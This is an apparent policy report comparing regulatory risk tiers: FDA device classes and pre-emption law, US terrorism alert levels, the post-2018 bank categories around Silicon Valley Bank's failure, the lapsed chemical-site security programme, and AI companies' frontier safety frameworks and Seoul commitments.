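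Patients needed many of the Class III devices that FDA cleared through 510(k). Between 2003 and 2007 it cleared 30 submissions for automated external defibrillators, which bystanders use to restart a heart, and 35 for implanted blood access devices. Requiring a full application for each could have raised prices and perhaps led some makers to give up. The Institute of Medicine saw no public-health crisis from unsafe devices and thought that long clinical use gave some confidence in the older ones. It also found that nobody had the data to determine whether 510(k) had helped or hindered innovation.

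This is a good argument for a temporary exception, and for moving a device to Class II once doctors understand it well. It is a weaker argument for keeping a device in Class III for decades without the review. If FDA thought defibrillators were safe enough for the lighter route, it could have lowered their class and written special controls. FDA could also enforce the review requirement without forcing all existing devices off the market. Under the 2016 order, a company that applied on time could keep selling its existing hip implants while FDA reviewed the application.

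### Why one Class III maker faced a lawsuit and another did not

Approval would also have changed what injured patients could claim. In the United States, people hurt by a faulty product usually sue under state law, but federal law sometimes blocks such claims, which is called pre-emption. The 1976 Amendments contain a pre-emption clause that bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements that apply to it. The Supreme Court has twice decided how this clause applies to a Class III device, both times in cases against Medtronic.

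Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker that failed in 1990. She needed emergency surgery, and her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Medtronic had notified FDA of the lead under section 510(k) in October 1982 and received clearance by the end of November. When Lohr and her husband sued in Florida, Medtronic argued that the clearance was a federal requirement about the lead's design, which a Florida jury could not contradict.

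The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1996. It noted that FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval review and 20 hours on a 510(k) review. Quoting the appeals court, it said the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". FDA had never formally reviewed the lead's design for safety and had not required it to take any particular form. Its clearance letter had warned Medtronic that describing the lead as officially approved would be misleading and unlawful.

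Medtronic also argued that federal rules on manufacturing and labelling, which did bind it, blocked the Lohrs' claims. The Court held that these rules were too general to do so, because they applied to almost every device and reflected no federal judgement about this one. Congress had created the 510(k) exception to preserve the existing state of the market, in which a maker could be sued for negligent design. The ruling let the Lohrs try to prove their case but did not make Medtronic liable.

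Charles Riegel's case concerned a balloon catheter, which a doctor inflates inside a blocked artery to widen it. FDA had given the catheter premarket approval in 1994. Two years later it burst in Riegel's artery, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. His doctor had used it in a heavily calcified artery, against the label's instructions, and had inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the label's limit of eight. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

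This time Medtronic won, eight votes to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion first held that federal law imposed requirements on this particular catheter, because FDA had reviewed the design for safety and the maker could barely depart from what FDA had approved. It then held that a New York jury would be adding to those requirements, because a verdict that the catheter should have been safer would in effect order Medtronic to make a different one.

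| | Lohr's pacemaker lead | Riegel's catheter |
|---|---|---|
| Class of device | III | III |
| Route to market | 510(k) clearance in 1982 | Premarket approval in 1994 |
| What FDA had judged | Equivalence to an older device | Safety and effectiveness |
| Was the maker bound to a design approved as safe? | No | Yes |
| Could the design claim go ahead? | Yes | No |

Both products were in Class III, so their class does not explain the different results. Pre-emption depends on whether a federal "requirement" applies to the device, and being in Class III did not by itself create one. FDA created requirements for the catheter when it reviewed and approved the design, but it had deferred the review that would have created them for the pacemaker lead. Medtronic therefore had legal protection only for the catheter, the device it had taken through review.

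Despite this protection, a patient can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke FDA's rules, for example by departing from the approved design. A state that awards damages for such a breach adds nothing to what federal law requires. The Riegels raised this argument too late for the Court to consider it.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, thought the decision turned a law meant to protect patients against them. Congress had passed the Amendments while hundreds of Dalkon Shield lawsuits were under way, and she found no sign that it meant to end such suits. She quoted a former FDA chief counsel who described approval and lawsuits as separate layers of protection, because even a thorough review can miss a danger. FDA had since changed its position and supported Medtronic. A law review note, *Bright Line Ruling in Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, similarly objects that if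 FDA approves a device by mistake, the patient bears the loss. Scalia answered that a jury sees the person a device has injured but not the patients it has helped, so juries would tend to demand safer but less useful designs.

Under these rulings, a company that used 510(k) saved money at the start but remained exposed to claims about its design, while a company that went through approval gained a strong defence. The deferral therefore left patients with a cleared metal hip less protected before their operation but more able to sue after it. If FDA had approved the ASR before sale, *Riegel* would have blocked many of the claims that Johnson & Johnson paid to settle.

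The principle should not be applied too broadly, because it rests on the wording of one clause about medical devices. Ginsburg pointed out that the same Act has no such clause for drugs. An AI company that sets and checks its own thresholds has no comparable federal approval to rely on.

During the consultation on the 2016 order, someone asked FDA to confirm that patients could still sue over metal-on-metal hips cleared through 510(k) before approval became mandatory. FDA declined to give a general opinion. It said that *Lohr* might be relevant, but that the result would depend on the state and federal requirements in each case.

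## 2002 to 2011: colour-coded terrorism alerts and public trust

The US government displayed the risk tiers of the Homeland Security Advisory System to everyone, whereas FDA wrote its device classes for manufacturers and reviewers. From March 2002 to April 2011, the system rated the danger of a terrorist attack as green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) or red (severe).

The colour-coded alerts show how people respond to a prominent danger label that comes with almost no instructions. For the public, they were not a tier whose requirements were repealed or postponed, because the system never required the public to do anything.

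### Five colours and few instructions

The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) created the colour-coded alert system. It defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, so orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely large one. The American Psychological Association objected to combining the two in 2002, according to *Color Bind* (2007), a study by the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen of why the system failed.

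The system bound only the federal executive branch and was voluntary for states, cities and businesses. Under the directive, a change of colour "shall prompt" protective measures, but each federal agency wrote its own. The directive suggested measures that agencies "should consider", such as keeping non-essential staff out of threatened buildings at orange and closing public facilities at red. It set no penalty for agencies that did too little.

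Citizens had even less guidance. The American Red Cross's *National Homeland Security Threat Levels* (August 2003) offered recommendations because families and businesses were still asking what yellow meant for them. At yellow, the Department of Homeland Security's *Citizen Guidance on the Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) advised people to practise alternative routes to work. At orange, it advised them to check on neighbours, take care when travelling and "Be Patient" about delays and baggage searches.

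### Sixteen changes in nine years

The government changed the level sixteen times, eight up and eight down, according to a chronology from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It never used green or blue. The first five increases put the whole country on orange for 10 to 30 days each, about three months in all. The last three covered only particular sectors: financial firms in and around New York and Washington in 2004, mass transit in 2005 and aviation in 2006. DHS used red once, for three days in August 2006, and only for flights from the United Kingdom to the United States. It then left aviation at orange and the rest of the country at yellow for nearly five years.

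Officials did not always follow their own criteria. An unnamed official told the press at the time that the administration lowered the level to yellow in February 2003 so that it could raise it to orange, rather than red, when the Iraq war began. That September, DHS decided to raise the level only on "credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack on American soil". In July 2005, after the London bombings, it raised the level for mass transit even though it said it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States.

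Shapiro and Cohen found no evidence that any of the eight alerts led to an arrest. They also wrote that none ended because the authorities broke up a terrorist cell, although the official chronology lists "the disruption of potential terrorist operations" among the reasons for ending the first alert. An alert might still have deterred an attacker without anyone finding out.

The alerts cost cities money, but nobody knows how much. During the orange alert of March 2003, the US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending an extra $69.5 million a week. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) notes that only 145 of the Conference's 1,185 members answered its survey, that they had no guidance on what to count, and that nobody checked their figures. Nextgov's *High alert status costs cities* (2003) reported that New York put its costs at about $5 million a week and San Francisco at $2.6 million.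 Martin O'Malley, then mayor of Baltimore, called the figures "very subjective" but said that mayors would defend them. One state estimated that the same alert had cost it $3.7 million but could document only $1.3 million. Costs were also uneven. The Southeast Missourian's *Terrorism alert bills pile up for state and local officials* reported that during a later alert, Los Angeles had already spent $9.3 million when New Hampshire, Colorado and many smaller cities were reporting no extra cost.

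### Why an alert needs trust and a known action

The federal government had to persuade cities to put more police on the streets and companies to hire guards, because it could not order them to. Shapiro and Cohen argue that it could do this by sharing details of the threat or by building enough confidence in the system that the alert alone would convince people.

They express the argument with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

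P(attack, given an alert) = P(attack) × P(alert, given an attack) ÷ P(alert)

The last term includes false alerts, so the more common people think these are, the less an alert changes their estimate. Each potential target then divides the result by the number of targets the alert covers, and pays for protection only if the expected loss is greater than the cost.

Suppose a company would lose $10 million in an attack and could prevent the loss by spending $10,000 on guards. It thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack somewhere in the country this month, and that the government would issue an alert before 80% of attacks. The table shows what the company should do after an alert if it thinks the government also issues alerts in 4% of months without an attack, and what changes if it thinks the figure is 20%.

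| Perceived false-alert rate | Targets covered | Chance of an attack, given an alert | Company's expected loss | Worth hiring guards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100 | 17% | $17,000 | Yes |
| 20% | 100 | 4% | $3,900 | No |
| 20% | 10 | 4% | $39,000 | Yes |

Narrowing the alert to ten targets makes up for the lost trust. But companies outside the ten would feel safer and might relax, and terrorists could switch to one of them. Publishing details can also expose intelligence sources. For these reasons Shapiro and Cohen prefer building trust to revealing more about the threat.

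However, trust tends to decline, because people raise their estimate of the false-alert rate each time an alert passes without an attack or an arrest. An alert that deters an attack looks to the public like a false one, so a system can lose credibility by deterring attacks.

Some studies of hurricane and tornado warnings find that people respond less after false alarms, while others find little or no such "cry wolf" effect. These results may not apply to terrorism alerts, because people can see whether a storm arrived and how near it came, but they rarely learn what became of a terrorist plot.

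Even a trusted alert achieves little if its recipients do not know what to do. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, officials were unsure which measures each agency would take during a red alert. One large city planned to evacuate into a neighbouring state after a radioactive attack but had not told that state, which planned to close its highways during a red alert.

Shapiro and Cohen therefore proposed that DHS negotiate a list of measures with states and industry in advance, along with the kind of intelligence that would justify each one. An alert would name a region and the measures wanted there. Because costly measures would require stronger intelligence, a power company asked to double its guards could infer that the threat was serious without seeing the intelligence itself. France already attached specific actions to each level of its Vigipirate plan, such as replacing rubbish bins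 with plastic bags. The French government could order these steps, but the American proposal would still have depended on voluntary cooperation.

### Belief, trust and action

People may believe a warning without trusting the institution that issued it, and even those who do both may take no protective action. Debates about the colours often failed to distinguish between belief, trust and action, a distinction that surveys about trust in AI companies also need to make.

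Shapiro and Cohen cite polls from around 2003 in which 73% of respondents could name the current alert level, 57% thought the system provided useful information, and 9% had changed their daily routines because of the alerts. Each figure comes from a different survey, so together they do not track the same people from awareness to action. The figures also do not directly measure whether people believed the alerts, since someone can find an alert uninformative and still conclude that an attack has become more likely.

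The 9% figure does not show that people disbelieved the alerts. When DHS raised the level to orange in December 2003, officials advised the public to carry on with their holiday trips, so a person who believed the alert and followed the advice would have changed nothing. Kenneth Allen, who ran the Partnership for Public Warning, an advocacy group, told Congress that such messages confused people because they described a credible and serious threat but did not call for any change in behaviour. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009), called an alert ineffective if it instils vague dread without giving people anything to do.

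Trust in the officials behind the alerts was a separate problem. In August 2004, three months before a presidential election, 38% of likely voters thought officials might be using the alerts for political reasons. In another poll that month, 40% of the public thought increases in the alert level were at least partly political. Yet a 2004 study by Robb Willer, which Shapiro and Cohen cite, found that President Bush's approval rating rose by about 2.75 points after major terrorism warnings, controlling for the economy and other events. The warnings could apparently raise the president's approval while many people doubted the motives behind them, so a single survey question about "trust" would not capture both.

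The record on protective action by cities and states is mixed. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert in September 2002 but took no unusual measures during later ones. Utah raised its own alert level for the first alert but stayed at yellow during later ones because it had received no specific information. Shapiro and Cohen describe their evidence of falling confidence among local officials as anecdotal.

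GAO's survey covered three alerts between March 2003 and January 2004 and shows no clear decline in states' responses. Of 40 states that described their response to the last alert, 16 mostly strengthened existing measures, 6 mostly added new ones, 5 mostly kept their usual measures unchanged, and 13 did a mixture. Their answers for the two earlier alerts were similar. But GAO asked about the type of response rather than its size, and the first alert it covered was the country's third, so the survey would have missed an early drop like the one in Phoenix.

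Federal agencies spent less on successive alerts, but not necessarily because they had stopped believing them. In GAO's survey, 11 of the 15 agencies that reported extra costs for both the first and third alerts had lower average daily costs for the third. Five of the 11 said they had permanently raised their normal level of security, so they had less to add at orange. Three said they had used fewer measures, and one of these explained that specific information about the third threat had helped it choose the right ones. Some officials complained of "code-orange alert fatigue", meaning that more than a few days at orange drained their security resources, which can happen even when the threat is real.

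There is better evidence that officials wanted clearer information. GAO found that agencies and states generally had not received specific threat information or guidance, which they thought made it harder to choose protective measures. Four local governments said they had added few measures because nothing indicated that they were at risk. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60% to 80% of state and local organisations wanted to know more about the type, place and time of a possible attack. These are officials' own explanations, and they do not show how much more anyone would have done with better instructions. Experts on warnings about storms, disease and chemical leaks recommend saying what the danger is, where and when it may occur, and what to do. GAO thought the same principles applied to terrorism, although terrorists can read a detailed warning and change their plans.

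### A replacement with an expiry date

In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, gave a task force 60 days to review the colour-coded alerts. The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force found indifference among the public at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. But it thought the system had worked reasonably well for governments, emergency services and companies, which had used the colours to plan their responses.

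Shapiro and Cohen concluded two years earlier that state and local governments had almost completely marginalised the system. The task force included mayors, governors and police chiefs who had used the system, but it was also advising the department that ran it. Both accounts may be partly right, because a police force can benefit from having written a plan for an orange alert even if it pays little attention to the current colour. Shapiro and Cohen also credited the system with giving officials a common vocabulary.

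The colours could confuse even people close to the system. When DHS's advisory council met to adopt the report, one member said that New York, Washington and probably most other big cities had been in "a permanent orange" since 2001. The chairman replied that he thought most of the country was at yellow and only aviation was at orange (Homeland Security Advisory Council, *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, 2009). The mistake was understandable because New York City had at times used the same colours to set its own level at orange.

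The task force split evenly on whether to keep the colours, but it agreed that levels rose more easily than they fell. Under the existing system, officials could leave aviation at orange for years by doing nothing. The task force proposed that any raised level drop back to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up, so officials would have to defend leaving an alert in place.

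Napolitano adopted the principle but dropped the colours, which she said had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics" (The Washington Times, 2011). The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced them on 26 April 2011. It had two kinds of alert: "elevated" for a credible threat, and "imminent" for one that was also specific and expected very soon. In *New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), the White House promised that each alert would summarise the threat and that the government would share whatever information it could to help people protect themselves. Each alert has an expiry date, which the secretary can extend if the threat changes, according to Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*. Alerts therefore end by default, unlike the Class III status of metal hips, which lasted for decades while FDA deferred the review.

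It is hard to say whether the new design improved trust or led more people to protect themselves, because DHS did not use it for years. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) described the system as "silent since its inception". Perhaps no threat in those four years met the higher standard. But officials also had a reason to avoid issuing alerts. They now had to describe a particular threat and give an end date, which would make a false alarm easier to recognise. EPA had similarly avoided listing air pollutants when a listing meant more work.

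## 2018 to 2026: bank categories with lighter rules and chemical plants with no enforcer

The terrorism alerts that replaced the colour codes expire unless an official extends them. Congress had also put an expiry date on the government's power to make high-risk chemical plants protect themselves against terrorists, and the plants' duties lapsed in July 2023 when it failed to renew that power in time. In 2018, Congress had deliberately loosened the rules for mid-sized banks, and regulators also chose to reduce those banks' duties.

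### A higher threshold and four categories for banks

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The act required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to set stricter rules for all bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules covered capital to absorb losses, cash and easily sold assets to meet withdrawals, tests of how each company would fare in a crisis, and plans for winding it up.

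In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the general threshold for stricter rules to $250 billion in assets. It let the Fed decide whether to keep those rules for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion.

The Fed used this discretion in 2019 to sort large banks into Categories I to IV by size and other signs of risk, such as how much business they did across borders. Category I had the strictest duties and Category IV the lightest.

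Category IV banks gained a good deal of freedom from the liquidity coverage ratio, which tests whether a bank could meet withdrawals during a 30-day crisis:

liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The full rule requires at least 100%. Before 2019, banks like those later placed in Category IV had to meet a less stringent version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. The 2019 rule removed that requirement for them unless a bank had at least $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding, which comes mainly from financial markets and institutions.

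Category IV banks still had to meet capital minimums, run a liquidity stress test every quarter and report their liquidity to the Fed every month, so the category was not a hollowed tier. But new entrants, including Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), did not have to meet all of the category's requirements immediately.

### Silicon Valley Bank under both sets of rules

SVB depended on technology companies and uninsured deposits. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. The table, based on a Federal Reserve analysis, compares SVB's duties when it failed in March 2023 with those it would have had without the 2018 Act and the 2019 rule.

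| Duty | As a Category IV bank | Under the earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | None yet | Full 100%, published every quarter |
| Internal liquidity stress test | Every quarter | Every month |
| The Fed's own stress test | Every two years, starting in 2024 | Every year, starting in 2020 |
| Stress tests of capital run by the bank | None | Twice a year |
| Subtracting paper losses on bonds available for sale from capital | Optional | Required |
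| Plan for winding up the holding company | None | Generally every two years |

The lack of a wind-up plan for the whole group mattered less because SVB still had to file one for the bank, which held more than 98% of the group's assets.

The earlier rules would have applied the full liquidity coverage ratio to SVB because its foreign exposure exceeded $10 billion from the second quarter of 2020. In April 2023 the Fed used SVB's monthly reports to estimate that the ratio would have been 90.8% in December 2022, below the required 100%. SVB would have needed roughly $8 billion more in liquid assets. By February 2023 the estimated ratio was 82.6%, and the shortfall was about $14 billion. SVB would have missed the requirement in all twelve months from March 2022, with a low of 73.2% in September.

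SVB would have passed the lighter version of the ratio, which counts only 70% of the outflows, in all twelve months. But it did not have to meet either version. Its wholesale funding crossed $50 billion in December 2022, and the rules gave it until the fourth quarter of 2023 to comply.

The effect on capital was smaller. Subtracting the paper losses would have cut SVB's main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the minimum.

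All these estimates, including the 17% gap between SVB and the old standard, assume that SVB would have run its business the same way under stricter rules. The Fed points out that SVB might have held more liquid assets, or kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the full ratio. Below that threshold, it would have faced only the less stringent version, which it would probably have met.

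### Would the earlier rules have saved the bank?

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to take another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. California's financial regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

The liquid assets required under the full liquidity ratio would not have covered a run on that scale. If a 17% shortfall was worth $14 billion, the full requirement was about $80 billion, and over two days depositors had withdrawn or were about to withdraw $140 billion. The Fed accepts that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though it thinks they would probably have made SVB more resilient.

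A better argument for the earlier rules is that they might have made SVB fix its problems before anyone panicked. SVB would have had to publish its liquidity ratio, face the Fed's stress test every year from 2020 and test itself for its particular weaknesses. The liquidity rule also requires a bank to practise turning its assets into cash, and the Fed found that SVB had no workable plan for raising cash in a crisis. This argument is speculative, though, and a published shortfall could have frightened depositors into leaving sooner.

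The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* objects that the Fed blamed the 2018 reform when it should have blamed inflation and its own interest-rate rises. The Fed had an interest in stressing other causes, and higher rates reduced the value of SVB's bonds. But SVB's managers were responsible for removing the bank's hedges against rising rates.

Even the duties that still applied to SVB did not work well. It had to run internal liquidity stress tests and hold enough liquid assets to pass them. It failed the tests and changed some of its assumptions so that the risk looked smaller. Supervisors rated its liquidity as strong from 2017 to 2021. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, they identified weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. The bank failed before they had finished downgrading its rating.

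The lighter rules contributed to this poor supervision. The Fed found that supervisors did not want to appear to impose large-bank standards early, given what policymakers had told them. They also inherited a good rating from SVB's time as a smaller bank, which made a downgrade harder. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance telling supervisors to assess future risks as well as financial indicators.

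Some Fed staff had noticed that the lighter rules left a gap. In a 2022 review of liquidity at several large banks, they paid particular attention to internal stress tests because the Fed had removed or relaxed the liquidity coverage ratio, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The review did not include SVB.

The looser rules probably made SVB weaker and its supervisors slower, but the evidence does not show that the earlier rules would have saved the bank.

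### Four tiers of chemical sites

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, listed more than 300 chemicals, such as chlorine. Any site that held at least a set amount of one had 60 days to report it to DHS. The rule therefore covered businesses in farming, plastics and pharmaceuticals as well as chemical manufacturers.

The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then decided whether the site was high-risk. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* explains that the agency considered the threat of an attack, the site's vulnerability and the likely consequences. Much of the method is secret, but underground storage counted as less vulnerable, and a large population nearby could make the consequences worse. CISA sorted high-risk sites into four tiers, with the most dangerous in Tier 1.

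The owner of a site in any tier had to write and carry out a security plan suited to that tier. The plan had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access, computer security and background checks. CISA inspected most sites every one to two years and could order an owner to correct faults. In June 2023, 3,242 of the more than 45,000 sites that had reported chemicals were in one of the four tiers, and CISA had approved plans for 3,070 of the tiered sites, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*.

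The tiers therefore had clear duties and an active enforcer, but both depended on a law that Congress had to renew every few years.

### The failed renewal

In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Senate supporters wanted to pass the extension before the summer recess, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it on 26 July. The programme's authority expired on 28 July.

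Paul argued that the rules favoured big companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. Kinnard and Santana reported for the Associated Press, in *The US government is eager to restore powers to keep dangerous chemicals*, that he was willing to vote for the extension if the Senate also adopted his plan to check whether proposed programmes duplicated existing ones.

The lapse was therefore only partly an accident. Paul blocked the bill deliberately, but neither chamber had voted to end the programme or decided what should replace it. Mark Green, who chaired the House committee responsible, said of Paul's move, "that's not what we discussed". Green had asked GAO to study the possible effects of ending the programme, and he told Bloomberg Government, "I guess we'll find out this way" (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*).

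The regulation was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in June 2026. But CISA says on its website that it can no longer require sites to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans, and that it will not inspect them under the programme. It only "encourages" owners to maintain their security measures. The four tiers are a clear case of hollowed tiers, because all the programme's duties stopped binding on the same day.

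Some owners still have duties under other laws. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) found that at least 550 of the roughly 3,300 sites then in the programme, about 16%, also came under other federal programmes. The other 84% or so may not have come under any other federal programme.

The list of high-risk sites is also going out of date because nobody has to report new chemicals. Kelly Murray, who ran CISA's chemical security work, estimated that about 440 more sites would have reported in the first year after the lapse. In 2023, CISA calculated that 89 million people lived or worked within two miles of a high-risk site. A year later, Murray told a seminar that the agency no longer knew that number (Murray, 2024, *State of Chemical Security*).

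### What the inspectors and the vetting had found

Before the lapse, CISA carried out about 160 inspections a month. In about 35% of them, it found at least one security problem that the owner had to fix. Typical examples were unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing or incomplete background checks.

CISA completed 14,105 inspections between 2008 and 2023 and took 108 enforcement actions, fewer than one for every hundred inspections. Matt Fridley, the security director of the chemical distributor Brenntag, described the inspectors' approach as "find it and fix it". Enforcement power may have made owners more willing to cooperate, but the programme's everyday value seems to have come from outside inspectors visiting and noticing problems.

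Murray calculated that CISA had missed about 1,650 inspections in the year after the lapse. Applying the 35% rate, she estimated that roughly 577 sites might have at least one undiscovered gap. This projection counts each missed inspection as a different site and assumes that owners would not find the gaps themselves.

The programme also checked staff, and visitors who wanted to enter sensitive areas unescorted, against the government's terrorist watchlist. DHS has since disclosed that 13 of about 500,000 people were on the list, or one in 38,000. *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) puts the number of names at 9,000 a month just before the lapse. At those rates, about 360,000 names would have gone unchecked by the end of November 2026, and about nine would have matched. A match means that the government connects someone with terrorism, but not that the person planned to attack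 the plant.

### Which safeguards companies kept

Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse, because companies had already spent years protecting their sites. He doubted that any of them would "run out and tear down their fence".

He was wrong that nobody would notice. CISA's inspectors learned the next day that they could no longer process reports and that upcoming inspections were cancelled. Chemical companies complained immediately. Police and fire departments later asked companies what they might be "walking into" if they had to respond to an emergency, according to the American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* (2024). But these groups already dealt with the plants or the programme, so their reactions do not show whether people living nearby knew.

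Paul's point about fences is stronger. A company gains little by removing a fence it has already paid for, and it has its own reasons to prevent theft. Fridley said Brenntag could and would keep following its security plans, but he worried that companies under financial pressure might not.

Guards, training and regular checks are easier to drop than fences, because a company has to keep paying for them. In her 2024 presentation, Murray listed reduced security staff, discontinued security measures and more chemicals stored at unsecured sites among the effects of the lapse. She gave no numbers, and CISA was campaigning to get the programme back. A site that acquired dangerous chemicals after July 2023 may never have built the fence Paul had in mind.

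The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, surveyed 79 member companies in January 2024, six months after the programme lapsed. Sixty-two had owned regulated sites, 355 in all. Ninety-six per cent wanted Congress to restore the programme, and companies expected to consider changing security measures and spending if the lapse continued. The survey did not track what companies later did. The respondents may also have been unusually committed to security, since they belonged to a group that had lobbied for renewal.

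It is still striking that companies wanted the government to regulate them again. Of those surveyed, 92% said the inspections had helped them design or improve their security plans. Some may also have feared that separate programmes run by individual states would be worse, as 56% opposed them.

Watchlist checks are different. A company can pay for an ordinary background check, but it cannot check staff against the watchlist without the government's help. A safeguard like this can disappear when the law lapses even if every company wants to keep it. In the survey, 56% of companies had no other adequate way to vet their staff.

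SVB is a less encouraging example of what a firm does when a safeguard becomes optional. It was free to hold enough liquid assets to meet the full ratio, but it was below 100% at the end of every month the Fed checked. This is weak evidence about banks in general, since the Fed examined SVB because it had failed, and other Category IV banks may have been more careful.

### The chemical programme in late 2026

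Congress has not restored the programme. Paul became chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee in January 2025. A few days earlier, the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2024) had concluded that renewal would not happen. The government also withdrew a proposal to update the standards that January, according to the blog's *OMB Announces Withdrawal of CFATS NPRM* (2025).

CISA still runs ChemLock, a voluntary programme that offers free advice and training to any site with dangerous chemicals. Murray wrote in 2023 that ChemLock was "in no way a replacement" for the old rules. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported a plan to eliminate the programme in the 2026 budget. ChemLock survived, but GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, found that CISA had stopped most of its on-site assessments. The number of CISA staff working on chemical security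 fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025.

Representatives of six companies and three industry associations told GAO that site owners no longer knew whom to contact at CISA and trusted the agency less. They mainly blamed the loss of experienced staff, so the decline in trust cannot be attributed to the lapse alone. The companies were also too few to represent the whole industry.

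GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily have their staff vetted. The old vetting system had cost about $500,000 a year. DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026 because of the legal, privacy and resource problems of handling personal data. It said its existing help, including ChemLock, was sufficient.

There is no good evidence on whether the lapse has caused harm. Neither CISA nor GAO has identified an attack or theft that resulted from it, but this is only slightly reassuring, because the programme guarded against rare events and Murray said that companies were reporting incidents later and less often. In June 2026 CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects of the lapse. GAO tried to use the programme's old inspection data but judged them unreliable because CISA no longer maintained them properly. The Fed could estimate SVB's shortfall month by month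 because Category IV banks still had to report their liquidity, but chemical sites no longer have to report anything to CISA under the lapsed programme.

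## 2023 to 2025: AI companies tie safeguards to capability thresholds

Unlike the chemical-site tiers, whose duties ended when a law expired, the capability thresholds in AI companies' frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, two governments announced that much of the industry had agreed to publish similar policies.

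### The promise made at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea held in Seoul in 2024. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and to monitor how close its models come to those thresholds. The companies also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds.

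That is a strong if-then commitment, but it is weaker on the other facts in the six-fact test. Each company chose its own trigger, and the commitments included no enforcer or penalty. The only firm deadline was for publishing a framework, which the companies had to do by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They could change their approach later if they told the public why.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Ten of the twelve on METR's list were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two were the chip designer NVIDIA and the coding start-up Magic. But when the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the twelve frameworks, it named six companies that had signed the commitments and published no framework: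 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The commitments set no consequence for missing the deadline.

### How Google DeepMind's framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets thresholds that are supposed to lead to action. The main ones are "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if Google added no safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.

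Suppose Google has a new model that might help people make biological weapons. The model reaches the critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Before the first external release, staff test the model on specific attack scenarios, giving it tools like those a capable user might add. They also set an alert threshold slightly below the critical level, in case the model crosses that level before the next full assessment.

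If the model reaches that level, staff add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and verifying its users' identities. They test the safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to agree before Google releases the model.

This last step is the firmest part of the framework, because Google says that external releases "take place only after" the approval. But Google does not name the approving body or define acceptable risk in numbers. That body may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is just as dangerous and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk.

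That escape clause makes sense for a single company, since holding back a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. It works badly if every company adopts it, because the least careful developer then sets the standard for the rest.

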